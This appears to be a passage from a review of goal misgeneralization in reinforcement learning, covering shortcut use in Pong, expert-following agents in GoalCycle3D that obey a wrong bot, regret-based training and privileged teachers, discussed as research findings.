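where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training, yet their preferences roughly formed a ranking. The figure measures how consistent the preferences were, and not how well anyone could have foreseen them from the training history.

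Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and valued the new feature less than they would have otherwise.

To explain this, Brown and Young proposed a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. In the simplest case, the value $v$ of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on that object then changes these feature values in proportion to

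$$(1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v)),$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The change shrinks to zero as $v$ approaches $1/\tau$. In other words, training stops adding value to a goal once the agent values it enough.

Learning one goal early can hinder learning a later one. For example, suppose learning stops when the goal's total value reaches 1, and the agent learns about colour and shape equally fast. It trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross.

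| | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. Training adds only another 0.5, which red and cross share equally. If the agent had trained on the red cross alone, cross would have reached 0.5 instead of 0.25. The agent now values diamonds more than crosses, even though it trained on crosses last.

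The full model also allows agents to learn some features faster than others, and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. Fitted only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well overall, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young trained only one agent per history. They argue that many similar histories partly make up for this, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason to be cautious about any single agent.

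Brown and Young did not study CoinRun. If their account holds there too, and an agent learns to run to the right before it learns to recognise coins, further training would do little to make it value the coin.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball past each other. The first to 21 points wins, so the difference in points runs from −21 to 21. A simple script moves the opponent's paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below it. The paddle is nearly always level with the ball, so an agent can find the ball's height by looking at the opponent's paddle.

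In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) describe a Pong agent that compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The researchers noticed this because they had built agents whose decisions people could read. Such an agent receives a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses its action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent relied on the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable guide.

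They then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. The readable agents fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary neural-network agents trained on the normal game.

Watching the agents play normally would not have revealed this. If the ball is below the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle almost certainly is too, so "move towards the ball's height" and "move towards the opponent's height" give the same action. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that achieves the maximum score. It chooses the correct action in an ordinary frame, but when the opponent is hidden, it moves down and misses the ball.

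Looking at which parts of the screen influenced the agent did not help either. Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that matter most for a decision. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for an agent that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent, but they would look much the same for an agent that uses the opponent to locate the ball. An earlier study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), obtained a different map from an agent that beat the scripted opponent over 95% of the time. As the ball approached, this agent attended to little besides its own paddle. The study concluded that the agent had overfitted to its opponent. This was a correct warning about Pong agents, but the map did not reveal the paddle shortcut.

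Hiding the opponent is a removal test, but a screen with one paddle missing is unfamiliar, and that alone might confuse a network. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also used a conflict test, in which a "lazy" opponent stops moving after it returns the ball and starts again when the ball comes back. Both paddles stay visible, but while the ball travels towards the agent, the opponent's paddle shows only where the ball used to be.

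Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) ran this test on agents from six training algorithms in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The table gives the agents' typical scores.

| Algorithm | Normal opponent | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

People who had practised on the normal game did better against the lazy opponent, so the new version was not harder. Blüml and colleagues prefer to test agents on simplified games because added difficulty then cannot explain why an agent does worse.

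The IMPALA agent lost only a few points, so playing Pong does not always teach an agent to depend on the opponent's paddle. IMPALA's lower score in the normal game does not explain the difference, because the C51 agent scored even lower there and its performance still collapsed. Blüml and colleagues suggest possible reasons related to how IMPALA trains, but did not test them.

These scores do not show whether the failures were goal misgeneralization, because an agent would lose either by competently lining its paddle up with a motionless opponent, which is the wrong target, or by moving about aimlessly. The decision tree shows that the readable agents were comparing the two paddles, but the evidence for the neural networks is less direct.

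Delfosse and colleagues repaired their readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent scored 17.5 in normal Pong, against 17.2 for the one that could see the opponent, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. Good play therefore didn't require the opponent's position, at least for an agent that received the ball's position as a number. The opponent's position may be more useful to an agent that learns from pixels. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes training agents in a home-made version of Pong with two kinds of opponent. Agents often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training against an opponent that always tracked the ball. Against one that tracked the ball only when the ball was approaching, the agent could not get above 15 points after 10,000 rounds. The paper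 suggests that the first group used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was. But the two opponents also played differently, so this may not explain the whole gap.

The correlation also misled a program designed to avoid such mistakes. Dillies and colleagues built a tool that works out a game's rules from the contents of the game's memory. For Pong, it inferred that the opponent moves at the same speed as the ball. The opponent actually moves towards the ball, but the false rule is simpler and fits the vast majority of frames. Because recordings of ordinary play cannot show which rule is correct, Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the opponent's speed changes with it.

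An agent's score can collapse in a modified game even if the agent hasn't learned a shortcut. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey while monkeys attack her. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and their coconuts, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues point out that the game gives more points for punching monkeys than for reaching the joey. The agent had learned what the reward favoured, so the fault lay at least partly in the reward. A designer could have spotted this in the unmodified game by watching whether the kangaroo ever reached the joey.

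Such tests now take much less computing time and programming. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) provides rewritten versions of more than 45 Atari games, whose rules researchers can change in a few lines of code. An agent can train from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor. In 15 of these games, agents trained on the normal version usually did worse on modified versions and rarely did better. Some modifications change the rewards or how the game works, so the average drop does not measure how common shortcuts are. To find a shortcut, researchers still need a modification that separates one specific cue from the goal.

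### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The designer has to know that the agent relies on the opponent before removing it from the inputs, and has to suspect that the coin's location matters before varying it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a training method that does not require the designer to identify the proxy in advance. The method searches for levels where the agent does much worse than it could, and trains the agent on those.

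The method relies on regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ with intended reward $R$, the regret is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Instead of using a fixed mix of levels, minimax-regret training imagines an adversary that picks whichever mix $\Lambda$ gives the policy the most regret, and looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

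$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

In the four-room example where one arrow in a thousand is wrong, the policy that follows the arrow has an average regret of only 0.001. But its regret is 1 when the arrow is wrong, and an adversary would show it only wrong arrows. The policy would then earn no reward, while one that looks for the object would still earn full reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result against the adversary is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any later mix of levels. They assume that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every level and have zero regret, which is the best possible result against the adversary. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that result has at most $\varepsilon$ regret on the worst mix, and so at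 most $\varepsilon$ on every other mix.

The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can choose, and it requires the reward to be correct in those levels, including strange ones the designer never considered. The guarantee is weaker if the adversary does not find the worst mix of levels or if the policy cannot observe everything about the level.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid-world games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. In each game, they varied the share of training levels that separated the proxy from the intended goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

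With standard training, agents in the corner game and in Keys and Chests pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues needed only 2% in CoinRun, so a share that works in one game may be far too small in another.

Two practical methods approximate the adversary. One saves the levels on which the agent seems to have the most regret and trains on them again. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the saved levels to find new ones. In the corner game, both methods taught the mouse to go to the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals, and some versions succeeded with fewer. The strongest version, which combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, performed well in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

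Regret usually can't be calculated exactly, because that requires knowing the best possible reward in every level. A program can work this out in a small grid, but elsewhere the training method has to estimate it, for example from the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in that level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training. When chests are scarce, an agent that hoards keys is unlikely to get a high reward by chance, so the method underestimates the best possible reward. The agent's regret then looks small, and the method skips the levels it should be using.

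The methods also struggled when levels that separated the goals were very rare, and saving old levels cannot help if no such level appears. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals. When the researchers allowed changes that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even though the original training mix contained no such levels. The designer had to give the program a way to move the cheese out of the corner, but didn't need to know that the mouse was heading there.

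## An agent that follows an expert who knows the answer

In Pong, the opponent's paddle accidentally revealed the ball's height. Designers sometimes add a second player on purpose, so that a learning agent can watch and copy it. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind did this in GoalCycle3D, a simulated 3D world with bumpy ground and obstacles. They introduced it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) and published a revised account in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023).

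Each world contains several coloured spheres. The agent earns points by entering them in a particular repeating order, for example red, blue, green, yellow and then red again. The reverse order also counts. The agent gains one point for entering a correct next sphere and loses one for entering a wrong sphere, after which it must continue as if that sphere were the first it had entered. The first sphere of an episode always earns a point. The simulation draws a new order and new positions for every episode. The agent perceives its surroundings through simulated laser beams, which detect the type and distance of each object they hit and the colour of each sphere, but not the correct order.

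With $n$ spheres there are $(n-1)!$ circular orders, and two of them are correct. A random guess therefore succeeds with probability $2/(n-1)!$. This probability is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

The second player is a scripted bot programmed with the correct order. The agent is rewarded only for entering the right spheres itself, not for following this expert, but following is an easy way to find them. An agent in the four-room example could ignore the arrow and look into the rooms, whereas here it has to watch the bot or find the order by trial and error. The team's 2022 paper gives a short argument that, in simple settings, an agent must lack some information of this kind to learn to use the expert. If it could tell every situation apart and see everything that determines its reward, the bot's movements would add nothing, and reinforcement learning would not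 teach the agent to use them.

### Making the expert disappear

The team named its best agent MEDAL-ADR, after the five ingredients of its training. M stands for memory, which lets the network retain information over time, and E for the expert bot. D is expert dropout, which makes the bot vanish and reappear. AL is an attention loss, which also trains the network to predict where the bot is. The correct positions come from a sensor that the policy never receives as input. ADR is automatic domain randomisation, which widens the range of training worlds as the agent improves. It makes the worlds larger, bumpier and more cluttered, and it varies the bot's speed and how often the bot vanishes, but not whether the bot's order is correct.

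When the researchers left out the memory, the expert or the attention loss, the agents scored zero. The agent trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

Expert dropout works within an episode. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the agent can detect the bot at step $t$ and 0 if it can't. At each step, the simulation switches the bot's visibility with a small probability $p$:

$$e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1-e_t & \text{with probability } p,\\ e_t & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

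An episode lasts 1,800 steps, and automatic randomisation could set $p$ anywhere from 2/1800 to 40/1800, so the bot appeared or vanished between 2 and 40 times per episode on average. An agent that can only follow earns no reward while the bot is hidden, so training favours one that remembers the order it has seen.

De Haan and colleagues used dropout to discourage a network from relying on a misleading input. The GoalCycle3D team wanted its agent to rely on the expert, and used dropout to make the agent remember what the expert had shown it. In both cases, dropout teaches an agent to cope when that information is missing. In GoalCycle3D, it gave the agent no reason to doubt the expert when the expert was visible, because the expert was always going the right way.

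### A score for following and remembering

To measure what an agent takes from the expert, the researchers run it under three conditions: with the bot visible for the whole episode, for the first half only, and never. Call the agent's scores $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{half}}$ and $A_{\text{solo}}$, and the expert's own score $E$. The difference $A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}$ is what the agent gains from constant company, and $A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}$ is what it gains from an expert who leaves halfway. Dividing each by $E$ makes easy and hard worlds comparable, and the cultural transmission score, or CT, is the average of the two:

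$$\text{CT} = \frac{(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}) + (A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}})}{2E}.$$

Suppose the expert scores 20. The table shows three idealised agents.

| Agent | Bot always visible | Bot visible for first half | Bot never visible | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the order itself | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only follows | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows, then remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

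The independent agent gains nothing from the bot, so both differences are zero. The pure follower keeps up with the bot while it is there and stops scoring when the bot leaves, which gives (20 + 10)/40 = 0.75. The third agent needs a demonstration but then manages alone, so it gains 20 points in both conditions and gets (20 + 20)/40 = 1.

Agents that behave differently can have the same CT score. An agent that gets 15 points with the bot, 15 when the bot leaves halfway, and 0 alone has a CT of 0.75, the same as a perfect follower with no memory. An agent that gets no points in any condition has a CT of 0, as does the independent agent. Because the bot is never wrong in the three conditions, a CT of 1 doesn't show what the agent would do with a bot that was wrong.

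### From following to independence

The researchers watched these abilities develop in an agent that trained in a small, flat world with four spheres and no automatic randomisation. The agent first learned to move and explore, but scored little. It then learned to follow the bot, and its CT rose to 0.75. With more training, it began to remember the order while the bot was hidden, and its CT approached 1. Finally, its CT fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising, because it had learned to work out the order by trying spheres and then to go round them more efficiently than the bot. The bot always passed through the centre of each sphere, although touching the edge was enough.

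Following seems to have been a stepping stone to this last ability, since an agent trained without an expert never scored at all. The team deliberately kept MEDAL-ADR from reaching the last phase because they were studying imitation, and an agent that can find the order by itself has little reason to imitate. Automatic randomisation kept making the worlds harder, so that watching the expert continued to work better than experimenting. The finished MEDAL-ADR agent could not solve the task if the expert bot never appeared.

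To isolate the effect of dropout, Bhoopchand and colleagues compared two agents that trained in worlds with five spheres and no automatic randomisation. One had expert dropout, and the other could always see the bot. The agent without dropout improved faster early in training, so a designer looking only at early training scores would have preferred it. But it had the lower CT because it depended on the bot's presence.

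A longer test showed the dependence clearly. The bot accompanied the agent for 900 steps and then left for nine more periods of 900 steps. MEDAL-ADR kept scoring well for several of these periods, although its training episodes had been only two periods long. The agent without dropout could not solve the task even in the first period after the bot left. The results were similar when replayed recordings of a human player replaced the bot, though all the recordings came from one member of the team.

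*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) found a related difference among simpler simulated learners. While an expert was present, every learner that watched it did better than the best solitary learner. After the expert left, learners that had used its behaviour to estimate the value of each action still performed well. But one type that had let the expert directly influence its choices did worse than a comparable learner that had never had an expert. So a learner's performance beside an expert may not even show whether the expert helped it learn.

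### Information or mere company

A high CT does not quite prove that an agent learns from the bot. An agent might know how to find the order but do so only when another player is present. It would then do badly alone and well with the bot, so its CT would be high even though the bot gave it no information.

Bhoopchand and colleagues ruled this out with a design that psychologists use to study imitation in animals, which Dawson and Foss introduced in a 1965 experiment with budgerigars. The experimenter chooses a task with two equally good solutions and demonstrates one of them to each animal. If the animals mostly use the solution they saw, they are imitating it. GoalCycle3D has two equally good solutions because the correct order earns the same points in both directions. The bot chose its direction at random, so an agent that responded only to the bot's presence would match its direction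 about half the time, while one that used the bot's information would match it nearly always. Across 1,000 trials, every complete correct cycle that MEDAL-ADR made went in the bot's direction.

This is strong evidence that the bot's route determined the agent's route, but the agent could have memorised either the order of the colours or a path across the ground. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the bot leaves while keeping the order the same. An agent that had memorised a path would then go to the wrong places. The two-option design also cannot show whether the agent would reject a bad demonstration, because both options are correct.

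### An expert that is always wrong

The team also tested bad demonstrations. When the bot took an incorrect route for the first half of an episode and then left, the agent kept repeating that route. In another episode, which appears only in the 2022 paper, the bot took the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent still followed it.

The agent could follow an expert bot that moved imprecisely, although it had never encountered one in training. When the researchers added random noise to the bot's movements, the agent could still identify the right order and remember it until the noise passed 30%. Even at 50% noise, it succeeded by following the bot while it was present. However, a well-executed demonstration of the wrong order would mislead the agent.

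Shah and colleagues turned this into a systematic conflict test by pairing MEDAL-ADR with an "anti-expert", a bot that always went to an incorrect sphere next. The bot stayed visible throughout. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres across with obstacles and five spheres.

Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E. From any sphere, only its two neighbours in the circle can be correct, so a bot that always chooses wrongly has to skip a sphere at each step, going A, C, E, B, D. An agent that follows it earns a point for A, because the first sphere always counts, and loses a point for each of the other four. After one round it has −3 points, compared with 5 for an agent that follows the real expert.

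MEDAL-ADR followed the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy. An agent that moves at random or does nothing usually ends with 0 or 1 point, but this agent built up a large negative score. It collected so many penalties because it could still find its way around the obstacles and keep up with its partner. It would have lost far fewer points if it had got stuck, as it did when its view was upside down.

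Many of the examples in Shah and colleagues' paper come from environments they built to produce goal misgeneralization, but this one comes from MEDAL-ADR, an agent that Bhoopchand and colleagues had trained to study imitation and that already had the fault. It is therefore better evidence that such failures can arise without anyone trying to cause them, though we can't infer much from one agent about how often they do.

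### Was following a mistake?

The agent's behaviour can be defended, because the bot it followed had been reliable throughout training. If the agent lost a point while following, it had probably accidentally touched a wrong sphere on the way, and the best response was to keep following. A policy that followed the bot regardless of penalties would have scored as well in training as one that checked whether the bot was right. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the result unsurprising for this reason.

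Shah and colleagues reply that the agent's network receives the previous step's reward as an input, so the agent could in principle easily detect that the bot's order is wrong. It could follow the bot to two spheres, receive the penalty, and start experimenting.

Even a very trusting agent should give up on an anti-expert bot within one round of the spheres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent starts out thinking one bot in a thousand is an anti-expert. Suppose also that it enters a wrong sphere by accident one time in ten when following a good bot, and every time when following an anti-expert. Each penalty then multiplies the odds that the bot is an anti-expert by ten. After three penalties in a row, the bot is about equally likely to be good or an anti-expert, and after four the odds are ten to one that it is an anti-expert.

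The calculation fails only if the agent starts out certain that bots are never wrong, because then no number of penalties can change its mind. Its training supported that belief. The defence therefore explains why the agent learned to follow, but it does not show that following was a way of pursuing reward. "Follow the bot" and "enter the spheres in the right order" were indistinguishable in training, and the agent's behaviour with the anti-expert fitted the first.

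A better objection is that the agent may not have learned to use the number it receives as input. The team kept MEDAL-ADR out of the phase in which agents experiment, so the agent may have had little practice at revising its route after a penalty. If it could not have learned to do so with a little tuning, its failure would not count as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues credit the agent with the ability to navigate and imitate, but these abilities are not enough to discover a hidden order.

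Two observations weaken this objection. Standing still would have avoided the penalties, so the agent could have done better without discovering anything. In the episode where the bot started on the right route and then switched to a wrong one, the agent had also just seen the correct order for 900 steps. The same agent could carry on by itself when a bot left after a demonstration of that length, so it very likely had the answer in memory, but it followed the bot anyway. Policy C in the four-room example treats the arrow the same way. However, the evidence comes from a single plotted episode, and Shah and colleagues' anti-expert was wrong from the start.

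Following the bot would have been correct if the designers had meant its route as an instruction. *Any2Act* (2026) describes a robot policy that is supposed to do the task shown in a demonstration. The error in the robot's predicted arm movements was nearly the same across five different demonstrations of the same task, but rose by 59% when the demonstration showed another task. For that robot, sensitivity to the demonstration is a sign of success. In GoalCycle3D, the reward came only from the spheres, so the bot's route was just evidence about the task.

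### Training beside unreliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones that pursue other objectives. The agent should then learn when to copy and when to explore, which researchers on animal behaviour call selective social learning. Shah and colleagues support the idea and report that a similar change worked in CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. But they caution that designers have to anticipate every kind of variation that will matter later.

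In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained agents beside experts that were sometimes wrong. The researchers wanted to know whether successive generations of agents could learn from each other and improve, which requires each generation to copy its predecessor without depending on it completely. They corrupted the privileged information the expert received, so it still moved purposefully but sometimes towards the wrong thing. They also made the expert less visible during each episode, from always visible in the first attempt to never visible in the last.

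In the simplest task, agents guessed the digits of a hidden sequence, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each error. Agents trained beside very accurate experts later improved less from generation to generation. Cook and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, because an agent with a near-perfect expert has little reason to learn for itself. When the experts were too random, agents also did poorly, because they never learned to use anyone else's behaviour. With experts of intermediate accuracy, successive generations surpassed the noisy experts the agents had trained beside.

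The best amount of expert error depended on the task. In Goal Sequence, a small grid world adapted from an earlier version of the sphere game, agents did best with experts that were more accurate but still imperfect. Cook and colleagues think this is because agents there have to find their partner and then follow it around, which makes learning from it harder. But performance usually dropped slightly in the last attempt or two, when the agents were mostly or entirely alone, so they still relied on demonstrations somewhat too much.

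These results support part of the proposed remedy because they show that an expert's errors in training can make agents learn more for themselves. They are weaker evidence about anti-experts, because Cook and colleagues measured how much agents improved and how they performed alone, but did not pair them with a partner that was always wrong.

Adding anti-experts to the training mix, the obvious next step, could create a new shortcut in the five-sphere game. The anti-expert's route A, C, E, B, D uses every connection between spheres that is *not* part of the correct circle. An agent that knows the bot is always wrong can therefore find the correct order by connecting the pairs of spheres that the bot never visits in succession. If every training partner were either always right or always wrong, an agent could use its first penalty to decide whether to copy the bot's route or invert it. It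 would score well with both kinds of partner but not with one that was wrong half the time.

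## Robots trained with measurements they will lose

The expert in GoalCycle3D was part of the agent's surroundings, so the agent could watch it. A simulator can also supply measurements that no robot could make for itself, such as the robot's exact position, the layout of the building or the contents of every room. Designers often use these measurements in training even though the real robot will not have them.

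As with any privileged information, the risk depends on which part of the system receives the measurement. A policy that takes it as an input may fail when the measurement is no longer available. If only a teacher receives it, the student cannot depend on it directly, but learns from actions that make sense only with the measurement. If only the critic receives it, the finished policy cannot depend on it, because the designer discards the critic after training.

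A privileged critic helps by separating skill from luck. Training with a critic makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted. Suppose a robot has to find a key that happens to lie right beside it. A critic that receives only the robot's observations will predict a search of average length, so training credits the robot's actions for a lucky start. If the critic also receives the key's location, it will predict quick success, and the actions get no such credit.

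Such a critic can still bias training. According to *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), critics given only the state of the environment produced biased training signals, and Baisero and Amato removed the bias in 2022 by also giving the critic the agent's history. The history matters because two robots in the same spot can have different prospects if only one remembers where it has already looked. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) show that a critic does not need the whole state. Their framework allows it to use any state-dependent signal without biasing training, and well-chosen signals matched or beat the full state in their experiments.

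### The poisoned doors

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the term imitation gap for the difference between a teacher's policy and that of a student who sees less. Their main example has $N$ doors. Door 1 has a combination lock with the same code in every episode. Entering the right code earns 1 point, and a wrong code earns nothing. The other doors are unlocked. Opening one of these doors, chosen at random in each episode, earns 2 points, and opening any of the rest loses 2 points.

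The teacher is told which door hides the 2 points and opens it immediately. The student isn't told, so its best policy is to learn the code and take the 1 point from door 1. The teacher never demonstrates this policy because it can always get 2 points instead.

What the student learns instead follows from the way imitation training works. Let $o$ be what the student observes and $h$ what only the teacher sees. The teacher takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_T(a\mid o,h)$, and the student with probability $q(a\mid o)$. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is high when the student gives a low probability to the teacher's actions:

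$$L(q) = -\mathbb{E}_{h\mid o}\Big[\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid o,h)\,\log q(a\mid o)\Big].$$

The student's probabilities cannot vary with $h$, so the average over $h$ applies only to the teacher's:

$$L(q) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid o)\,\log q(a\mid o), \qquad \bar\pi(a\mid o) = \mathbb{E}_{h\mid o}\big[\pi_T(a\mid o,h)\big].$$

This loss is smallest when $q = \bar\pi$, by Gibbs' inequality. A student that imitates perfectly therefore learns the teacher's action averaged over everything the student cannot see, and more demonstrations will not change that.

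With four doors, the average gives door 1 a probability of zero and each of the other doors a probability of one third. The student's expected reward is

$$\tfrac13(2) + \tfrac23(-2) = -\tfrac23.$$

With $N$ doors, one of the $N-1$ unlocked doors pays 2 and the other $N-2$ cost 2, so the expected reward is

$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}.$$

The student averages a reward of 0 with three doors, and its average approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. The teacher always earns 2, and a student that knew the code would always earn 1.

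The imitation loss also ranks the best policy last. A student that guesses among the three unlocked doors has a loss of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, which is the lowest a student can achieve. The best policy is to always choose door 1, but a student that does this gives zero probability to every door the teacher opens, so its loss is infinite.

This student fails because it lacks information its teacher had, unlike the cloned driver in de Haan and colleagues' example, which failed because it received a brake light signal it should have ignored. A language model can have the student's problem when it learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer.

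### Teachers that never need to look

A privileged teacher also doesn't demonstrate how to search. In a second example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a line with its goal at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. The student sees only a short distance, so from the middle it cannot tell which way the teacher will go. It learns the average of the two cases, stepping left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view.

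Suppose each end is ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead. The sensible policy is to walk toward one end and turn round if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The student instead walks at random, taking 81 steps on average to see an end and about 91 to reach the goal.

Weihs and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional version with the goal in a random corner of a square. They varied how far the teacher and the student could see, and trained 25 students for each combination. Students performed nearly as well as their own range of vision allowed when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. They performed much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther, although the largest differences in range did not always produce the worst students.

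### Imitating only where the student can

Their remedy, called ADVISOR, has the student imitate the teacher only in situations where it can reproduce the teacher's actions, and learn from reward elsewhere. To identify these situations, they train an auxiliary policy that sees what the student sees and does nothing but imitate. Let $d$ be the distance between the teacher's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's in a given situation. Imitation then gets the weight

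$$w = e^{-\alpha d},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and the student minimises

$$w \cdot L_{\text{imitation}} + (1-w)\cdot L_{\text{reward}}.$$

With four doors, the auxiliary policy can only guess, so it gives the teacher's choice a probability of one third. The distance is $\log 3$. With $\alpha = 4$, the smallest value the researchers tried, the weight is $3^{-4}$, or about 0.01. The student therefore learns which door to choose almost entirely from reward.

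The table compares ADVISOR with other methods on the doors and on two grids in which the agent must cross rivers of lava. One grid is dark, and the agent sees nothing there until it turns on the lights. The teacher navigates equally well in the dark, so it never turns them on. The highest possible score in the grids is 1, and each figure is an estimate of the best result from ten runs with random settings.

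| Training method | Poisoned doors | Lava grid | Dark lava grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Other mixtures of imitation and reward | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Recorded demonstrations | −0.09 | 0.96 | 0 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The imitator's −0.59 is close to the predicted −0.67. The reward-only agent presumably learned to avoid the unlocked doors but never found the code, which had ten digits and 59,049 possible values. Reward alone therefore does not explain how ADVISOR found it. ADVISOR probably succeeded because the student could ask the teacher for an action in any situation, including in front of the locked door. The code never changes, so the auxiliary policy could learn each digit, and imitation would have had nearly full weight at that door.

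The common method of training first on imitation and then on reward does not solve the problem. The imitator starts the second stage with a habit of opening unlocked doors, so it has to unlearn that habit and then find the code by chance.

ADVISOR also helped in a more realistic task, in which a simulated robot had to reach given coordinates in an unfamiliar building and the teacher knew the shortest path. The robot succeeded 88.2% of the time with ADVISOR, compared with 79.0% with reward alone and 76.7% with imitation alone. When the robot had to find a type of object instead, it learned much faster early in training with ADVISOR, but its final success rate was 29.9%, slightly below the 31.6% with reward alone.

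The weight measures whether the student can predict the teacher, but a predictable teacher can still be wrong. In one lava grid, the teacher gave random instructions near the exit. The auxiliary policy could not predict these instructions, so the student learned from reward there, and ADVISOR scored 0.94. A teacher that always gave the same wrong instruction would be easy to predict, and the student would imitate it with nearly full weight.

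### A teacher that acts on what it shares with the student

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) changes the teacher instead. It trains two encoders, networks that turn an observation into a list of numbers, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's. Training makes the two lists similar when the observations come from the same moment and different when they come from different moments. Information that only the teacher has doesn't help to match the lists, so the encoders tend to leave it out.

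The teacher then learns from reward, but its policy receives only the encoded observation. To create the student, the designer keeps this policy and replaces the teacher's encoder with the student's.

One test, called Corners, takes place on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent starts in the centre and has 60 steps to reach a target corner, but only the teacher can see which corner is the target. An ordinary teacher goes straight there. Its clone reached the target in 24% of episodes, about the same as picking one corner at random. With RAIL, both teacher and student succeeded every time. Visiting all four corners takes at most 28 steps, so a teacher that doesn't know the target can still find it by searching, and a student can copy the search.

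Mammadov and colleagues checked what the encoded observations contained by training a small network to predict the target corner from the teacher's encoding at the start of an episode. It was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A similar network recovered the agent's own position, which both teacher and student could see, 100% of the time. The researchers tested for the corner only at the start because the agent's later positions can hint at it. A different network might still find the corner in the encoding, so the failed prediction doesn't prove that the information is absent. But the student's perfect score also suggests that the teacher was not relying on that information.

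In the normal version of RAIL, the reward trains only the policy, not the encoders. In a further experiment, the reward trained the encoders too. The teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell to 28%. Training the encoders on reward evidently favoured encodings that revealed the corner, because a teacher that knows the corner gets there sooner.

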